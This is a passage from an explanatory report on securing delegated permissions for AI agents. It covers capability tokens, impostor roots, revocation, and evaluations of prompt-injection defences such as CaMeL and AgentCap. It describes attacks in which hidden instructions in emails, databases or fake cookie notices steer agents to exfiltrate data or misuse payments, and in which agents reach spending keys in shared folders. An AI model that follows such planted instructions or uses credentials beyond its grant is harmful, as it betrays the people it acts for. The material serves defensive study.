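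AgentCap has the strongest evidence because it was tested on benchmarks that other researchers wrote, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Both hide an attacker's instructions in material that an agent reads. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, AgentCap reduced the share of successful attacks from 33.23 to 0 percent on AgentDojo and from 11.95 to 0 percent on InjecAgent. With the older GPT-4o, the share fell from 45.63 to 5.09 percent and from 23.24 to 8.63 percent. Some of the remaining attacks only required the agent to write something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used details that the paper's rules had left unprotected.

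When there was no attack, the protection lowered the agents' task completion rate by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the rules for each benchmark themselves, though they finalized them before the tests, and they ran each test only once. They have not yet tested the defence against attackers who adapt to it.

These benchmarks give an agent tools but no other agents to delegate to, so their results support checking each tool call but provide little evidence about narrowing permissions along a chain. AgentCap tested this narrowing only in its own scenarios, where it rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated permissions or reuse them in another session.

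Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. AIP checks a single-hop token in 0.049 milliseconds in Rust, and each further hop adds 340 to 380 bytes. In a trial with a real language model, AIP took 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2.75 seconds, or 0.086 percent. AgentCap checks a three-level chain in about 0.15 milliseconds. SentinelAgent needs about 20 milliseconds per step, mostly for the language model's judgement. Prakash ran all the trials on one computer, so delays between distant servers would add to the measured times.

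None of the tests included a false root. The closest was AIP's test of a token signed with the wrong key, but with a false root the key is correct and the wrong person holds it. Zou and colleagues argue that if an operator's login were compromised, the developer's separate signature would still limit the damage. But they assume that the registry checks developers and operators accurately, and a false root means that check has failed.

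Such a test would not be hard to run. A company could have a tester persuade the helpdesk to reset Ana's login on a trial system. The tester would then use that login to delegate to an assistant and a booking agent. Every signature and limit check should pass. The company could measure how much the tester was able to spend, how many other services he could reach, and how long it took for anyone to notice.

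## What capability limits do not stop

Capability checks don't verify the first grant in a chain, so they can't detect an impostor who has taken over Ana's login. An agent can also still make bad choices within its permissions. Capability limits do little about agents that combine their permissions, and they depend on someone choosing the right limits.

### An impostor at the root

Suppose an impostor has persuaded the helpdesk to reset Ana's login. Attenuation prevents any later permission from exceeding the root's, but he now controls the root. Unlike a thief who has only the booking agent's token, he can start a new chain whenever one runs out, so he can use Ana's full $10,000 for the month through twelve grants of $800 and one of $400. If each token had a tighter limit, he would just create more tokens.

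Designers of agent security tend to assume that the root is sound. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) lists "identity roots" among the things that agent identification systems depend on. Defences against misleading text make a similar assumption about the user. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that CaMeL, a defence described below, assumes the user's message is honest. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) also treat the user as trusted in *CapLite*. Their system lets an agent pay only recipients named in the user's request, so an impostor can satisfy the rule by entering his own account number.

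The best response is to give the root credential little authority on its own and to require fresh evidence before any high-stakes action. Surapani and colleagues would grant authority only when a specific action requires it. An agent could look things up with a narrow token, but the owner would have to approve again before it made a payment, deleted something or messaged an outsider. Tallam and Miller would require multi-factor approval for wire transfers.

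Suppose Ana's account permits $500 a month without confirmation, and anything above that needs the phone confirmation from the earlier worked example, which catches 80% of impostors. Suppose also that one failed confirmation locks the account. The impostor's expected takings for the month fall from $10,000 to $500 + 0.2 × $9,500 = $2,400.

The $500 has to be a running monthly total, and the check has to use something he doesn't control. If he opened the account himself under an invented name, the phone number is also his, so the company would need other evidence. This protection adds a step for the real Ana whenever she books an $800 flight.

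### An agent misled within its limits

In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. If an injection tricks the booking agent into buying a ticket for a stranger, the purchase can still meet every limit in the token. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that injected instructions succeed more often when the user's request doesn't specify the action.

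The best-known reply based on permissions is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It separates the model that decides what to do from the model that reads untrusted text. With CaMeL, Ana's request would go as follows:

1. A planning model reads Ana's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program: find the conference dates in Ana's mail, search for flights on those dates, buy the cheapest. It never sees the mail or the search results.
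2. Ordinary software runs the program. When a step involves reading text, the software calls a second, quarantined model. This model can return a value, such as a date, but it can't call tools.
3. The software labels each value with its source and with who may receive it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels.
4. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a policy for that tool. A policy might refuse any payment whose recipient came from an email.

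Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels capabilities. They belong to pieces of data, whereas the capabilities described so far belong to agents.

Suppose an email tells the agent to forward Ana's mail to a stranger. The planning model never reads the email, and the program has no step for forwarding mail. At most, the email can change the dates, which could still put Ana on the wrong flight.

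CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, according to Tallam and Miller. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections succeeded in the original tests. In one, the user told the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker had changed. Debenedetti and colleagues consider that case outside CaMeL's scope. In the other, the agent only quoted hotel reviews word for word, which the benchmark's text matching counted as a successful attack.

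Using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. Someone also has to write and maintain a policy for every tool, and Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules.

Other researchers have since tested CaMeL. Garby and colleagues reran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks, Xu and colleagues tried it with small models, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, used it in teams of agents.

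| Test | Setting | Tasks completed with no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues | Banking tasks, two models | 37.5% with the data policies on, 67% and 71% with them off | None in the completed runs with policies on |
| Xu and colleagues | 15 open-weight models, most of them small | 24.9%, against 59.4% with no defence | 20 of 13,935 |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Teams of agents, five models, no data policies | 21.6 percentage points fewer than with no defence, on industrial maintenance tasks | 0.2%, against 12.9% with no defence, on a version of AgentDojo for teams |

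CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in every test, but the agents finished far fewer tasks. Part of the loss comes from weak models. One small model failed to produce a working program in 68% of its runs, while the two strongest models in the team tests lost only 13.4 points. The rest is harder to avoid because the planning model has to write the whole program before it knows what the mail or the search results contain, so it can't add a step when something unexpected turns up.

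CaMeL also adds less protection for strong models on these benchmarks. Without it, no attack in the team tests succeeded against GPT-5.5, and only 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks adapted to a model may succeed more often than the benchmark's fixed ones.

Garby and colleagues also separated the effects of planning and data policies. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attacker needed a step that no sensible program for the task would include. Planning before reading is generally enough to block those attacks. The data policies matter for the other 47, where the program already contains a step the attacker could misuse, such as a payment.

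CaMeL's data tracking also misses some leaks, because it updates a value's label only when a line that changes the value runs. If the program skips that line because of a secret bank balance, the unchanged value reveals something about the balance but has no label showing that. Garby and colleagues built an agent on a language whose tracking they had proved sound, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had rewritten the file. Tracking the data's source can't settle that case, because the user has let whoever writes the file decide the payment.

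**Instructions that gain authority between agents.** Peters-Gill and colleagues found a weakness that matters more for delegation chains. They gave each of three agents CaMeL and asked the team to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The coordinating agent's planner never saw the instruction, but its program pasted the summary into a request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted line and added the email.

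Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. The text gained authority when it passed from one agent to the next, as doubtful evidence does when an office issues a certificate based on it. The fix is to send instructions and data separately and keep the labels on the data, so that the receiving planner never reads the data. This reduced successful attacks from 0.2% to zero and lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average. Ana's company would need something similar between the assistant and the booking agent, and the travel company would have to support it too.

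An attacker can also steer an agent without adding a step to its fixed plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, and these agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Their plans need many branches, such as "if there is a cookie notice, close it". An attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice so that the agent clicks on it as planned. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) tests one countermeasure, permissions that expire when the plan moves to another branch.

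Ana's company can reduce the remaining risk by putting more detail in the token. If the token names the passenger and the route as well as the airline, and the payment tool checks those details, a misled agent can't buy a ticket for a stranger.

### Narrow permissions that add up

Agents that each stay within their limits can still exceed a limit together, as when the assistant gives three of them $800 each. A running total prevents this only if it includes payments whose outcome is unknown. Zhou and Zhang describe how a booking agent can retry a purchase after a timeout because it doesn't know whether the first attempt went through. A payment service can recognize an exact repeat by its identifier, but a language model may choose another flight or split the purchase, which makes the second attempt look new. The service should therefore reserve the money before each attempt and keep it reserved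 until it knows the result. Checking the balance and reserving the money have to be a single step, or two agents could both claim the last $800.

Agents can also combine different kinds of permission. If A and B are the sets of requests that two agents may make, and R is Ana's set, then

A ⊆ R and B ⊆ R, so A ∪ B ⊆ R.

The symbol ∪ means everything in either set. Pooling tokens therefore never permits a single request that Ana couldn't have made herself. But the company may have had a good reason to keep the tokens separate. An agent that reads her calendar and an agent that sends mail can together tell a stranger when she will be away. Surapani and colleagues add that an agent with access to a calendar, locations, mail and contacts may infer relationships that none of these sources reveals alone. Their review lists limiting combined use among the main unsolved problems.

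The company can forbid certain combinations, as AgentCap does, but the rule has to keep applying to data as it passes from one agent to another. If the rule is checked for each agent separately, the calendar agent can pass what it has read to the mail agent.

**Keys in readable data.** An agent can also escape its limits by finding a credential in something it is allowed to read. Suppose Ana's assistant lets the flight-search agent read a shared folder of past itineraries, and a colleague once pasted the travel manager's API key into a note there. The graph now contains this path:

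```
Ana
 └─ grants permission to → assistant
     └─ grants permission to → flight-search agent
         └─ may read → shared travel folder
             └─ contains → travel manager's API key
                 └─ permits → spending from all 200 budgets
```

The flight-search agent has a spending limit of $0, yet it can use a key to reach every budget in the company. Both grants obey the attenuation rule, and no check on the chain of grants will find the problem because nobody granted the agent the key. The intruder in the Drift case was looking for the same kind of path when searching customers' records for keys.

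*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) discusses an attack that W. E. Boebert described in 1984. One program writes its permission into shared memory, and another program reads it and can then use it. The attack works only if programs can send permissions wherever they can send data. Many older capability systems prevented this attack. In most capability systems, the operating system or programming language keeps permissions separate from data, so a program that reads a file gets only data.

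API keys and bearer tokens are ordinary text, so a designer can't assume the confinement those older systems achieved will hold for agents on the web. Tying each token to a private key that stays on the agent's machine restores some of the separation. For API keys, the company has to search its shared data, then remove and replace any keys it finds, since someone may already have copied them.

An access graph can also overstate an agent's reach. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that an analysis of access control is too limited if it considers only how the graph is arranged. The behavior of the programs along a path also matters. If a program deletes anything that looks like a key before handing over documents from the travel folder, the agent may be unable to get a key even though the graph shows a path to it.

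### Turning "book my trip" into a scope

A request such as "Book my trip" states a goal, and somebody has to turn it into permissions. They must decide which airlines the agent may use, whether the trip includes a hotel, and whether the agent may cancel a booking it has already made. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent keeps stopping to ask, but every unnecessary permission increases the harm a misled agent can do.

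An agent's choice of plan matters as much as its permissions. The assistant could find Ana's dates by checking her calendar or by searching her whole mailbox. If it chooses to search the mailbox, a system that grants exactly what the plan needs will give it access to the whole mailbox. Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend comparing plans before granting any new permissions, and preferring one that works within the permissions the agent already has.

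A correct scope can also lose its details on the way to the verifier. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user approves sending one summary to Alice. The policy records this accurately, but the system issues a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would still let the agent write to Bob. Ana's limits are lost in the same way if "one ticket, up to $800, on Northern" becomes "flights:buy".

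**How well models choose.** Xu and colleagues tested Progent, a system in which the agent's own model writes the policy for a task and updates it after each tool call, on 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. The policies were often both too loose and too strict. They let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models, 676 in total. They also blocked 25 to 77% of the attempts to change something while an attack was under way. With no attack, task completion fell from 59.4% without the defense to 43.8% with it.

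In both model families that Xu and colleagues compared, the larger models let more attacks through. Without any defence, the larger models were also easier to mislead, so this doesn't prove that they wrote worse policies. The researchers didn't test leading commercial models, which may choose scopes better.

CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own system, uses ordinary code, not the model, to decide what to permit. The code reads the tool descriptions to find the details that matter, such as the recipient and the amount, and allows an action only if those details appear exactly in the user's request. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 28.1% of tasks when there was no attack. Ana would have to give more details before CapLite allowed any payment, since "book my trip" doesn't mention an airline or a price.

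The evidence on how well people choose is weaker. The Vercel employee apparently clicked "Allow All", but one case doesn't show how often people make that choice. Surapani and colleagues argue that frequent requests lead people to approve mechanically or to tick "remember my approval", but they don't measure either habit. The claim is plausible and fits NIST's warning about consent fatigue, but designers can't use it to work out how many requests a day are too many.

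Tallam and Miller propose sorting actions by risk. An agent could list calendar events after a basic check. It would ask for a quick confirmation before moving a file if any detail came from an untrusted source, and would need multi-factor approval to send money. They expect CaMeL to complete more tasks under this scheme but have not tested the combination.

Changing when the agent asks may help more. Zhou and Zhang suggest granting limited permission to explore first and asking for the rest once the agent knows what it needs. Ana's assistant could search for fares without any permission to spend, then ask her to approve a payment of $780 to Northern for flight 204 on 14 December, with Ana as the passenger. She can judge that request far more easily than a general one for $1,500, and her answer defines almost the whole scope of the permission. Surapani and colleagues would also show her which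 sources influenced the choice and let her edit the details. This works for a purchase with one decisive moment, but less well for an agent that handles her mail all day.

### Are capabilities too fine-grained to manage?

A company whose agents create thousands of short-lived tokens a day may doubt that anyone can keep track of them. An access list looks simpler because an administrator can open the list for Ana's calendar, see who may read it and delete a name.

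Miller, Yee and Shapiro wrote mainly to answer three other claims: that capabilities and access lists are equivalent, that capabilities can't confine a program, and that nobody can revoke them. But their comparison also answers the complaint about manageability. An access list has to name every user or program that may use a resource, so someone must update it whenever one appears or disappears. That is practical for employees, but not for programs that run for a few seconds. Administrators therefore give permissions to whole user accounts, and every program Ana runs gets all her permissions.

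With capabilities, a program that starts another program gives the new program the permissions it needs, and nobody has to update a central list. To let a sub-agent read Ana's calendar for ten minutes, the assistant passes it a narrower token. With an access list, the assistant would need either an administrator's help or permission to edit the list, and that permission usually covers every entry.

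This argument suits AI agents well, because they create sub-agents constantly. But Miller (2003), in *Notice of New Thread*, reported that the Usenix Security conference had rejected the paper, and wrote of "our failure to convince". In a mailing-list discussion, Frantz (2015) quoted Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering criticisms of capabilities with extensions to the capability model. The complaint is fair if a company's system lacks those extensions. The paper also compares designs without measuring how much work either creates for an administrator.

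The reply addresses the bookkeeping but not the choice of scope. An administrator who gives Ana's account access to her calendar makes one coarse decision. Agents that narrow their own tokens would make thousands of small ones, and Xu and colleagues' results suggest that small models would make many of them badly. An auditor may also find no single record of who can read Ana's calendar today.

Surapani and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches, using roles for broad permissions and capabilities for what agents pass on. Ana's role would set her monthly limit, and her agents would use tokens that each grant part of what the role allows. To keep the small decisions under control, the company's software could create those tokens from a few approved templates, such as one ticket for one named passenger on one airline within an hour. An administrator could review a dozen templates,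 which nobody could do for every token.

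## Cancel a bad root and everything issued from it

A company that carefully limits its agents' tokens may still discover that an impostor controls the account behind them. It then has to cancel the account and find everything that anyone obtained with it. Puerto Rico had a similar problem with paper documents, on a much larger scale.

### Puerto Rico voids its birth certificates

People born in Puerto Rico are US citizens, so an impostor can use a Puerto Rican birth certificate to get a US passport. Schools and other institutions on the island used to keep original certificates on file, where thieves could easily steal them. According to the *Puerto Rico Birth Certificates Law 191 of 2009 Fact Sheet*, about 40 percent of the passport fraud cases that the US Diplomatic Security Service had investigated in recent years involved certificates of people born in Puerto Rico. A stolen certificate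 could sell for up to $10,000.

In December 2009 Puerto Rico passed a law that voided every birth certificate issued before July 2010. Holders could buy a replacement with better security features for $5. The law also prohibited institutions on the island from keeping original certificates, because thieves had been stealing them from those institutions.

The change affected about 5 million people, 1.4 million of them on the US mainland, the Associated Press reported. The registry hired 47 temporary workers, according to the National Guard, but still could not keep up, and the government eventually moved the deadline to 30 October. The ACLU's *Puerto Rican Birth Certificates Issued Before July 1, 2010 Declared Void* reported more than 1.9 million applications since September. It also warned that some people needed photo identification to get the new certificate, and the new certificate to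 get photo identification.

Ohio's licence offices stopped accepting the old certificates months before the deadline. Smith (2010), in *Ohio BMV policy leaves people from Puerto Rico with identity crisis*, describes a 19-year-old, Alfredo Jose Pagan, who needed an identity card to register for a school-leaving exam and apply for a hotel job. Staff told him to come back in October with a new certificate. The state had asked its offices to suggest other documents in such cases, but nobody suggested any to him.

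Documents that people had already obtained with the old certificates mostly remained valid. The State Department stopped accepting old certificates as primary proof of citizenship, but this did not affect valid passports, according to a notice reproduced by Watson Immigration Law. *Effects of Invalid Puerto Rico Birth Certificates on the Form I-9 Process*, a federal notice, told employers not to recheck staff they had already cleared. The Defense Department kept people enrolled for military benefits, according to *Puerto Rican Troops, Families Need New Birth Certificates* (2010). These decisions spared millions of honest people a second round of checks, but also allowed impostors to avoid one.

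One impostor was Carlos Felipe Jaramillo Grajales, a Colombian. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Middle District of Florida's *Colombian Citizen Sentenced to Federal Prison for Adopting the Identity* (2026) sets out what he obtained in a US citizen's name:

- In 2003 he used an authentic Puerto Rican birth certificate and a Florida driver's licence to get a passport.
- In 2010 he registered to vote.
- In 2013 and 2023 the State Department renewed his passport, although the certificate behind it was void by then.
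- In 2017 his wife became a US citizen on the strength of her marriage to a supposed American.
- In 2024, after they had divorced, she applied for a fiancé visa for him under his real name. The government approved it.

A full list of what came from that birth certificate would have to include another person's citizenship and a visa in a different name.

The available evidence does not show whether fraud fell. In April 2015 the Miami Herald's *Puerto Rican birth certificates are sold to undocumented immigrants* called the result "unclear". It counted half a dozen new cases in Miami's federal court within a year, but noted that the court papers did not say whether the certificates were old or new. The U.S. Department of Justice's *50 Individuals Charged in Puerto Rico with Allegedly Trafficking Identities* alleges sales from 2009 to 2011, and its *14 Individuals Charged with Trafficking Identities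 of Puerto Rican U.S. Citizens* alleges sales up to April 2014. So the trade apparently outlasted the old certificates, but indictments can't show whether it shrank. A reporter interviewed for WLRN's *How Safe Are Puerto Rican Birth Certificates?* (2017) thought sales had continued "perhaps on a lesser scale", possibly with help from inside government offices.

The replacement process also had a weakness. Applicants on the mainland could order a new certificate by post with a photocopy of a passport or driver's licence, so an impostor who had used an old certificate to get a licence could use that licence to get a new certificate. In a case described by the U.S. Department of Justice, a Dominican woman who had lived for decades under a Puerto Rican woman's name obtained the victim's birth certificate from Puerto Rico in 2011, after the change, and got a passport in 2018.

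Puerto Rico could void only its own documents. Cancelling a root credential does not cancel the credentials other offices issued from it unless someone recorded the link and those offices agree to act.

### Cancel a chain in six steps

Suppose that Ana returns from two weeks' leave on a Monday and can't log in. The company discovers that the helpdesk reset her login for an impostor on the first day of her leave. It should take these steps in order:

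| Step | What the company does | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop new issuance | Blocks every grant, renewal and exchange that relies on Ana's login | The root behind each grant, and every server that can issue from it |
| 2. List every descendant | Traces tokens, agents, accounts and scheduled jobs from the day of the reset | Each credential's parent, issuer, holder, issue time and expiry |
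| 3. Cancel or let expire | Cancels anything that can spend, change data or renew itself, and lets harmless tokens run out | Where each verifier checks for cancellations, and its confirmation |
| 4. Replace keys | Changes every key and password the impostor or his agents could read | What each agent could read, and where each key works |
| 5. Review past actions | Looks for payments, messages and changes to undo | Logs that connect each action to a grant, including actions with an unknown result |
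| 6. Re-issue | Checks the real Ana's identity afresh, then grants new permissions | The new evidence, its date and who checked it |

If the company made the list before it stopped new issuance, the impostor could create another token while someone was still compiling it.

Cancelling tokens is not enough in step 3, because an agent's work can continue without them. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists queued messages, scheduled jobs, callbacks and reservations among the things that can outlive the program that created them. Suppose the booking agent has reserved a seat and left a message in the airline's queue to pay for it. The airline might still take the payment even after the company has cancelled the token, received confirmation that the task was cancelled and seen the agent's process end.

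Zhu and Wang propose giving each root a version number. To cancel a root, the company retires its current version, and each service then refuses any later action that relies on that version. In their tests, a scheduled action still went through in all three runs that used only a cancellation request or a stop on new grants. It failed in the two runs that also blocked the action at the service. The tests used no real outside providers, so they show that the logic works but not how readily an airline would adopt it.

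Their system also distinguishes "not finished" from "cannot tell". If the airline doesn't answer, the company should keep the case open, because a timeout does not prove that the payment stopped.

Zhou and Zhang explain that how much the company can still prevent depends on how far an action has gone. Withdrawing access to Ana's mail stops the agent from reading more of it, but the company needs separate controls on copies the agent has already stored. Once the agent has submitted a purchase, only the airline can stop it. Nobody can recall information that has reached a stranger. Revoking access doesn't replace exposed keys either, so after Salesloft revoked Drift's tokens, customers still had to change the keys in the copied data.

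For step 6, the company should first fix the helpdesk's procedure. It should then have someone who knows Ana check her passport in person, and ignore any evidence created during the two weeks, including a new phone number. Ana's own grants from before her leave are sound, but the impostor may have used or changed them, so she should confirm each one.

### Five ways to cancel a credential

| Method | How it works | Delay | Main weakness |
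|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | The issuer stops renewing the token | The rest of the token's life | Agents stop if the issuer is down for too long |
| Central status check | The service asks the issuer before each action | Until the next use | Every action depends on the status server |
| Revocation list | Services regularly download a list of cancelled credentials | Until the next download | A credential that nobody lists keeps working |
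| New root key | Services stop trusting the old signing key | Until every service has switched | Honest holders lose their credentials too |
| Forwarding object | The giver switches off an intermediary | Until the next use | The intermediary has to handle every request |

**Short expiry** can cancel credentials down a chain without a revocation list. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, a design in which a parent must regularly prove that it is still running. If the proofs stop, the credentials below it lapse after a limited time. This works well when an agent crashes or the company shuts it down, but it doesn't stop an undetected impostor, whose assistant can keep sending the proofs.

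Changing the root key cancels honest holders' tokens along with the bad ones, much as Puerto Rico cancelled all its old birth certificates. If Ana's company replaced its signing key because of one bad login, all its employees' agents would need new tokens. That disruption is reasonable if someone has stolen the signing key itself. A service that uses macaroons can avoid most of it by keeping a separate root key for each user and changing only Ana's.

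**A forwarding object**, which David Redell described in 1974, is a small program that forwards requests to a tool. The assistant gives the booking agent access to this program instead of direct access to the payment tool. If the assistant turns the program off, the booking agent loses access, and so does any sub-agent to which it passed the permission, because all their requests go through the program. The company must also be able to turn the program off, since an impostor who controls the assistant won't cut off his own access.

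Most companies will need a mixture of methods. Short expiry is a sensible default for every token, and companies can add a central check for payments and a revocation list for services that can't always reach the issuer.

### Why fresh issuance breaks automatic cancellation

When an agent delegates by narrowing its own token, the service can see the parent token and refuse the child if the parent is on its list of cancelled tokens. When a server issues a new credential instead, the service usually has no parent to check. The airline's server signed the payment token with its own key, so the token still passes verification after Ana's company cancels the permission behind it. OAuth's standard cancellation request doesn't help much, because it names one token and goes to the server that issued it.

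The airline may also have opened a customer account for the impostor in Ana's name. That account can have its own password and long-lived tokens, none of which appear in the company's records.

The two companies have to maintain the link themselves. The airline can store the identifier of the company's grant with every credential it issues from that grant, and the company can keep a list of the issuers it has sent grants to. When the company reports a false root, the airline can find the affected accounts. Their agreement should specify how quickly the airline has to act.

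A simpler safeguard is for the airline to require a new grant from the company each time it renews a token. If the company forgot to report a cancellation, the affected token would then stop working at its next renewal.

### Cancel one link and keep shared agents working

Ana's colleague Ben may use the same booking agent. If the company cancels everything below Ana's assistant, Ben loses the agent too. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose cancelling a single link and removing only the agents that have no other valid path from a root. In their notation, if G is the graph and e is the cancelled link, the agents that lose their permission are

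reach(G) \ reach(G without e).

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that some root can reach, and the backslash means "except those in". Ben's assistant still leads to the booking agent, so the booking agent stays in the second set and keeps working.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, running each 20 times. In all 320 cases where another path existed, VERA kept the shared agent, while cancelling the whole branch cut it off. These cases include repeated runs, so they represent far fewer than 320 different situations, and the researchers designed the workflows themselves.

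Cancellation that stopped at a company's border missed agents that should have lost their permission. This happened in all 880 test cases where the effects crossed the border.

**Several links at once.** A company that cancels a false root often has to remove more than one link, and it needs to calculate the result for all of them together. Suppose the impostor used Ana's account to authorize both an assistant and an expenses agent, and each gave the booking agent the same permission:

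```
Ana's account
 ├─ assistant ──────┐
 │                  ├─→ booking agent
 └─ expenses agent ─┘
```

Canceling either the assistant's link or the expenses agent's link alone leaves the booking agent with a path through the other. A program that checks each link separately and combines the results would therefore let the booking agent keep its permission, even though canceling both links leaves no valid path. In Liu and colleagues' random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of the sets they tried.

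VERA assumes that one valid path is enough. If company policy requires approval from both Ana and her manager, the software needs a different rule, because losing either approval should end the permission. The company should also trace each permission separately, since Ben's path lets the booking agent charge Ben's budget but not Ana's. Zhu and Wang would let shared work continue only after the system records a new authorization decision that does not rely on the cancelled root.

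If the impostor used Ana's mailbox to reset Ben's password, Ben's path looks independent but depends on the same bad evidence as Ana's. VERA would keep Ben's path unless someone had added the reset to the graph. Before keeping an agent because it has a second path, the company should trace that path back to its root.

VERA doesn't handle delivery of the cancellation notice, and a service that hasn't received the notice will keep accepting the old permission. Speed is a smaller problem. For a graph of 2,000 agents, finding the affected ones took 2.15 milliseconds and checking the signed proof took about half a second. A service checks the proof once per cancellation, not at every call.

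### How long access lasts after discovery

Suppose the company cancels the impostor's login at 10:00 on Monday. Just before that, the booking agent received a payment token that lasts an hour. The impostor also has a 90-day refresh token that the airline issued him that morning through the customer account in Ana's name.

| Credential | How the service checks it | How long it can work after 10:00 |
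|---|---|---|
| One-hour booking token | Offline, with no list | Up to 60 minutes |
| The same token | Against a list downloaded every 15 minutes | Up to about 15 minutes |
| The same token | With the issuer at each use | Not at all; the next use fails |
| 90-day refresh token, listed and cancelled | At the airline's server | No new tokens, but an existing one-hour token may run out its time |
| 90-day refresh token, missing from the list | At the airline's server | Up to 90 days, plus the life of the last access token |

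The missed refresh token could be used to obtain 2,160 consecutive one-hour access tokens over its 90 days. Each would be new, unexpired and correctly signed. Some servers also issue a new refresh token at every renewal, and if each of those lasts another 90 days, access could continue indefinitely.

The booking token can cost the company at most $800. If the airline applies Ana's limit of $10,000 a month, the missed token could cost about $30,000 over the 90 days. Completing the list is therefore worth more than cutting the booking token's life from 60 minutes to five. Before the list is complete, the company can also protect itself by telling the airline at 10:00 to refuse all charges in Ana's name.

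The company took two weeks to notice the impostor. A message to Ana's own phone on the day of the reset could have saved more time than any of these methods.

### Speed, outages and wrongful cancellation

Faster cancellation makes agents more dependent on the issuer. If 1,000 agents each hold one token that lasts an hour, the issuer handles about 1,000 renewals an hour. With five-minute tokens, it handles about 12,000, and an outage of more than five minutes stops every agent. A central status check increases this dependence further, because during even a brief outage the service must either refuse legitimate requests or risk accepting cancelled tokens.

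When a tool can't reach the status server, its response should depend on what the token permits. A payment tool should refuse the request, because a delayed ticket is usually easier to fix than a fraudulent payment. A search of public fares can continue using the last known status. The company should set these rules in advance, or an attacker could disable the status server to keep a cancelled payment token working.

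Quick cancellation can also hurt the wrong person. When William Woods tried to close the accounts in his name, the bank believed the impostor. Someone could call Ana's helpdesk, pretend to be her and report her account as stolen. If the helpdesk cancelled everything and issued the caller a new login, it would create a false root.

A report should therefore trigger an immediate, reversible suspension. The company could freeze Ana's spending within seconds, using the kind of temporary restriction that Khan and Syed propose, and leave cancellation and re-issue until someone has checked her identity.

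Ana also needs a way to work during the check. The Defense Department offered 90-day temporary cards to applicants still waiting for new Puerto Rican certificates. Ana's company could likewise give her a limited login for a day or two.
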